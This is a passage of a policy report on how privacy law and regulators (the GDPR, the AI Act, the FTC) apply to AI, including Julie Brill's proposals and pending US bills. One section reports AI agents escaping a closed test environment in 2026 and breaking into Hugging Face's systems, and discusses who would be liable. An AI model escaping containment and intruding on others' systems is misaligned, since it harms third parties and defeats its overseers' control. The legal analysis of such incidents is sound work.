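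The AI Act gives data protection authorities a narrower job. Under Article 74, governments must assign oversight of high-risk AI used in policing, border control, courts and elections to either the data protection authority or another body that meets similar conditions of independence. The state itself may misuse these systems, so it makes sense to choose a supervisor that ministers do not control.

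Other bodies supervise most of the rest. Financial regulators usually oversee the high-risk systems of banks and insurers, while product safety regulators cover AI in goods such as medical devices. Each country chooses its own supervisor for hiring, education and several other high-risk uses, and Spain created a separate AI agency. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can also oversee a system that a company builds on its own model.

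A single product can therefore have several supervisors. A health insurer that sets premiums using readings from fitness bands would answer to the data protection authority for its use of customers' data, and usually to the financial regulator for its duties under the AI Act. If it built its pricing tool on another company's general-purpose model, the Commission would supervise that model. The other agencies bring expertise that privacy regulators lack, but they will all have to share what they find, or each may assume another is dealing with a problem. Because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the GDPR remains the main source of privacy regulators' power over AI for now.

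### Whether privacy enforcement holds back AI

Some American officials worry more that privacy regulators will do too much than too little. Melissa Holyoak (2025), speaking as an FTC commissioner at the IAPP's annual summit, said in *Privacy Enforcement Priorities for the Digital Economy* that the agency should not hamper AI with "misguided enforcement actions or excessive regulation". AI developers need huge amounts of data, and she wanted the FTC to study how privacy rules affect their ability to get it and to compete.

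Holyoak did not claim to know the answer. A consent requirement might make competition fairer by holding every company to the same standard, but it might also favor dominant firms, because people may be readier to give their data to a company they already know. She called for economic research into both effects, and she supported strong enforcement in other areas, particularly children's privacy and the sale of sensitive data to foreign adversaries.

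Holyoak's concern about competition overlaps with Brill's. In 2019 Brill warned that rules aimed only at sharing data with other companies would help the largest firms, which can run an entire advertising business without sharing any. She proposed regulating companies' internal use of data as well. Applied to AI, that would mean a company could not escape the rules by training a model only on its own customers' data. Holyoak would want evidence of the costs before the FTC went that far. Those costs could be real, but a regulator that waits for conclusive research on a fast-moving industry may write rules for products that companies no longer sell.

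### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC's approach to AI now depends more directly on the president. When Congress created the agency in 1914, it allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the agency's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Slaughter was told only that her continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

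Slaughter sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the limit on removing FTC commissioners violated the Constitution. The justices also overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld the limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and so must be under the president's control, NOTUS reported in *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* (2026).

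A president can now dismiss a commissioner for wanting to investigate an AI company, or for refusing to. Supporters of the ruling can say that voters at least know whom to blame for what the agency does. Congress could still create the regulator Brill described more than six years before the ruling, but extra staff and rulemaking power would make the FTC stronger without making it more independent. EPIC's separate agency would probably have the same weakness, since it too would enforce federal law. State attorneys general and individuals who sue do not answer to the president, so they would matter more as a safeguard if the FTC stopped enforcing the law for political reasons.

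EU law protects data protection authorities much more firmly. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee the use of personal data. Under the GDPR, the authority's members may not take instructions from anyone, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by cutting short its data protection commissioner's term three years earlier. Governments can still weaken an authority by underfunding it. These protections also don't cover the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose AI models while trying to build up Europe's AI industry.

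## AI rules that privacy law does not supply

At Chatham House, Brill called for additional AI guardrails but did not say what they should be. Her later remarks on AI legislation are mostly about how lawmakers should proceed. In public texts and press reports, she does not appear to have named a rule that AI in general needs and privacy law lacks. The closest example is a set of facial recognition rules that she supported in 2019 and 2020 as part of a Washington state privacy bill.

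### Brill's remarks on AI legislation

In May 2025 Brill told a Fortune conference in Riyadh that governments had rushed to regulate AI partly because they felt they had "missed the boat on social media." She wanted lawmakers to step back and make sure that companies "across the spectrum", including startups, could carry out the laws. Nolan mentioned criticism of the EU's AI Act in *The pace of innovation in tech has accelerated from years to months*, but did not quote Brill naming any law.

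A month later she told Bloomberg Law that the states would "move forward" on AI as they had on data breaches and privacy, whatever came of talks about a federal law that would override state laws (preemption). In March 2026, after leaving Microsoft, she said there was "a deregulatory vibe" but "much more complexity" underneath, and that talk of deregulation overlooked the states (Whitford, 2026, *Deregulatory 'vibe' isn’t the whole story, former US FTC commissioner says*).

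Her forecast has held up so far. In 2026 conference slides, the law firm FKKS listed new state laws on chatbots and automated decisions, and laws in California and New York on the most powerful models. Those two states require developers to publish a governance framework and report safety incidents. The requirements apply only to developers that pass a $500 million threshold and whose models take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, so they don't cover the startups Brill was worried about.

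The comparison with data breaches is less encouraging for small companies, because every state now has its own breach notification law and Congress has never passed a general one. A startup that sells AI nationwide could face the same patchwork. To prevent that, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and his administration published a framework for a national law in March 2026. In Morgan Lewis' *Trump AI Framework* (2026), the lawyer Dion Bregman described this as a move from agency action toward legislation that might preempt state laws. Neither the order nor the framework overrides any state law by itself.

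### Facial recognition in the Washington Privacy Act

Brill went to Olympia in early 2019 to testify for the first version of the Washington bill, as GeekWire reported. The state Senate passed it 46 to 1, but the House never voted on it. In a later Microsoft post, *Our support for meaningful privacy protection through the Washington Privacy Act* (2019), Brill pointed out that makers of cars, aircraft, food and drugs must make their products available for safety tests. She wanted suppliers of facial recognition to let independent testers check their products for errors and bias.

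This goes beyond ordinary privacy duties because it applies to the company that makes the system as well as to the shop or employer that uses it on people's faces. It also covers how well the product works, whereas most privacy duties cover how someone handles data.

Brill backed a revised bill in January 2020. In Microsoft's *The new Washington Privacy Act raises the bar for privacy* (2020), she singled out four of its rules on facial recognition:

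- Suppliers must allow outside testing and act on the problems it reveals.
- Companies must normally get people's permission before adding them to a database.
- They must post notices in public places where they use the technology.
- A human must take part in critical decisions, such as those on mortgages and jobs.

The text from two weeks later, the Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute Senate Bill 6281* (2020), was weaker than her summary suggests. If tests showed that a product worked materially worse for some groups, the supplier had to plan a remedy, but only if the supplier, "acting reasonably", accepted the tests as valid. The supplier did not have to reveal trade secrets to testers. A shop could add a suspected shoplifter to its database without consent on reasonable suspicion based on a specific incident, though it had to review the list every year and let people challenge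 their inclusion. Some of the bill's other rules were stricter than anything in Brill's list. For instance, a company using facial recognition for important decisions first had to test it under the conditions in which it would operate.

The bill failed that spring, mainly because legislators disagreed over whether residents should be able to sue, according to Orrick's *Tale of Two Acts* (2020). Legislators did pass a separate law restricting public agencies' use of facial recognition, so they could agree on rules for one AI technology without agreeing on a general privacy law. But the rules Brill had praised, which applied to companies, failed with the bill.

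### Algorithms in the American Privacy Rights Act

In April 2024, Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers published a draft federal privacy law with broader provisions on AI. Large companies whose algorithms posed a "consequential risk of harm" would have had to write impact assessments and make them available to federal authorities and the public, according to DLA Piper (2024). The Washington bill, by contrast, kept its assessments confidential and let only the attorney general ask for them. The federal draft would also have barred companies from using personal data to discriminate against protected groups, and would have given people a right to opt out of some algorithms (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

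Under a second draft, in May, large companies that used AI for consequential decisions could either commission an independent audit or send a yearly internal assessment to an agency in the Commerce Department, according to the IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act cheat sheet*. The June draft dropped the algorithm audits and the civil rights protections. The National Consumer Law Center (2024) called the result "worse than no bill", and EPIC (2024) joined other groups in asking the House committee to restore what it had cut or stop work on the bill.

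The cuts were partly a concession to Republicans, according to Wikipedia's *American Privacy Rights Act*, but the bill still failed. The committee canceled its session on the day it was due to consider the text, and the bill expired in January 2025. Putting AI rules in a privacy bill can be a poor way to pass them, since lawmakers may give up those rules to win votes for the rest of the bill.

Brill discussed the April draft in an online conversation announced as IAPP's *Julie Brill and Cam Kerry react to the American Privacy Rights Act*. No transcript appears to exist, so her opinion of its algorithm provisions is unknown. Microsoft called the bill "a good deal" in a statement quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Federal Privacy Law, Sponsored By Microsoft*. The advocacy group took that endorsement as a warning and objected that the bill would override stronger protections in California, whose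 privacy agency was already drafting rules on automated decisions.

### Microsoft's proposal to license powerful models

Microsoft had gone much further in May 2023, when its president, Brad Smith, presented *Governing AI*, a plan for regulating the technology. Existing laws and agencies would continue to cover most uses of AI, but a new agency would license the most capable models. A developer would notify the agency before a large training run and have experts test the model before release. Data centers running such models would need licenses too. This was the company's position, and Brill does not appear to have publicly argued for licenses.

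Licensing would require AI developers to get permission in advance, which privacy law usually does not. Under the GDPR, a company generally decides for itself that its use of data is lawful and answers for the decision later. Jane Horvath, a privacy lawyer, said that a federal body to vet the most advanced models could help if its mandate were narrow. But she warned that licensing, mandatory audits and examination powers would build a "moat", according to Gibson Dunn's *Jane Horvath Quoted in Bloomberg Law* (2026). Brill raised a similar concern about smaller companies in Riyadh. Size thresholds like those in California and New York would reduce the problem, though a growing rival would still face the full cost once it reached the threshold.

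### A lender's scoring model

Privacy law already gives a rejected borrower considerable help. In the United States, the borrower can use the FCRA to fix an error like the false tax liens Brill found in Vermont. In Europe, the GDPR restricts important decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data.

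These rights deal with wrong facts and unexplained results, but the model may draw poor conclusions from correct facts. Suppose it treats irregular income as a sign of credit risk and so underrates musicians who always repay their loans. A musician's file would contain no error to correct. An explanation would give the reason for the refusal, but the lender would not have to prove that its model predicts well for people with irregular incomes. US lending law separately prohibits discrimination by race or sex, but musicians are not a protected group.

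The AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. It classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and sets requirements for training data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The Washington bill would have required companies to assess profiling that might affect some groups more than others. But most of a lender's scoring would probably have been exempt, because the bill excluded activities regulated by the FCRA and data that banks handled in compliance with federal financial privacy law.

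### A model trained on personal data from the web

A developer that copies web pages to train a model will collect facts about millions of people. Under the GDPR, it needs a legal ground for this even if the pages are public. Asking everyone for consent is impractical, so developers usually claim a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the interests of the people described. European data protection authorities accepted in December 2024 that a legitimate interest can be enough in some cases. Singapore's authority is more permissive. According to *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (Hahn and Alva, 2026), it says an exception for publicly available data can justify web scraping without consent.

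The right to deletion is hard to apply after a model has been trained. The developer can remove a person's blog post from its stored data, but the model may still reproduce parts of the post, and training a new model is expensive. The FTC made WeightWatchers destroy its algorithms, but an agency would probably hesitate to order the destruction of a model that millions of people use.

Even perfect compliance with privacy law would not address what a model can do. A developer could strip every name and address from its training data and still produce a model that helps criminals write malicious software. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply whether or not the training data was personal. All developers of these models must publish a summary of the training content, and those with the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them.

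### An AI agent that leaves its test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures that summer, according to LawAI (2026), an institute that studies law and AI.

Privacy law applies if an agent accesses personal data. Under the GDPR, the organization that holds the data must have protected it properly and must normally report a breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours. The agent's developer may also be responsible for any personal data the agent copied. But privacy law would not apply if the agent altered only software, however much damage it did. The duty to report also falls mainly on the organization that was breached, which may know less about the incident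 than the developer.

Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, thinks existing US law can deal with such cases. Zweifel-Keegan reported that in September 2026 Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to, and said it was too early for new laws. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into the safety controls and consumer data handling of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. But the unfairness test depends on injury to consumers, and the direct victim of an escaped agent may be another company.

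Ferguson's comparison is also weak when nobody told the agent to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that the main federal hacking law covers someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer. Prosecutors may find no person who intended the intrusion.

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty has significant limits and that regulators should interpret it broadly so that similar incidents do not go unreported. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is open to dispute whether the Act covers an escape during a test.

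### Whether existing privacy principles are enough

Hahn and Alva argue that regulators' guidance and enforcement show "there is no AI exceptionalism", and that familiar privacy principles still apply but companies need to build them into the technology. A company that promises to use data only for a stated purpose should restrict which tools an AI agent can use and which databases it can open. Before release, the company should test whether the agent tries to access data outside its task. After release, it should be able to reconstruct what the agent accessed and why.

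These are sensible precautions, and some of them might well have limited the Hugging Face intrusion. Hahn and Alva can also point to an FTC settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters. The FTC used its general powers to require the company to test AI before putting it to high-risk uses. The Washington bill would have imposed a duty much like this one on many companies.

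Hahn and Alva's argument is stronger for the lender than for the escaped agent. A lender cannot avoid using personal data, so a regulator can demand tests and records as part of enforcing privacy law. A developer testing an agent's hacking skills may use no personal data, and privacy law would then not require the same precautions, even though they are good engineering. Hahn and Alva mainly want to show that privacy law applies to AI, which is compatible with Brill's view that AI needs some further rules.

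### AI-specific law in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The postponed duties for high-risk systems will start in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For now, someone refused a loan in Europe has to rely mainly on the GDPR and on consumer and discrimination law rather than on AI-specific rules.

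Congress has passed no comparable law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, a requirement close to what Microsoft proposed in 2023.

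The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, addresses escaped agents most directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A victim like Hugging Face would therefore not need to prove that anyone meant to break in. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

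All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in force. If Congress passed one of them, the states could keep leading as Brill expected, unless the White House also won the preemption it has asked for.
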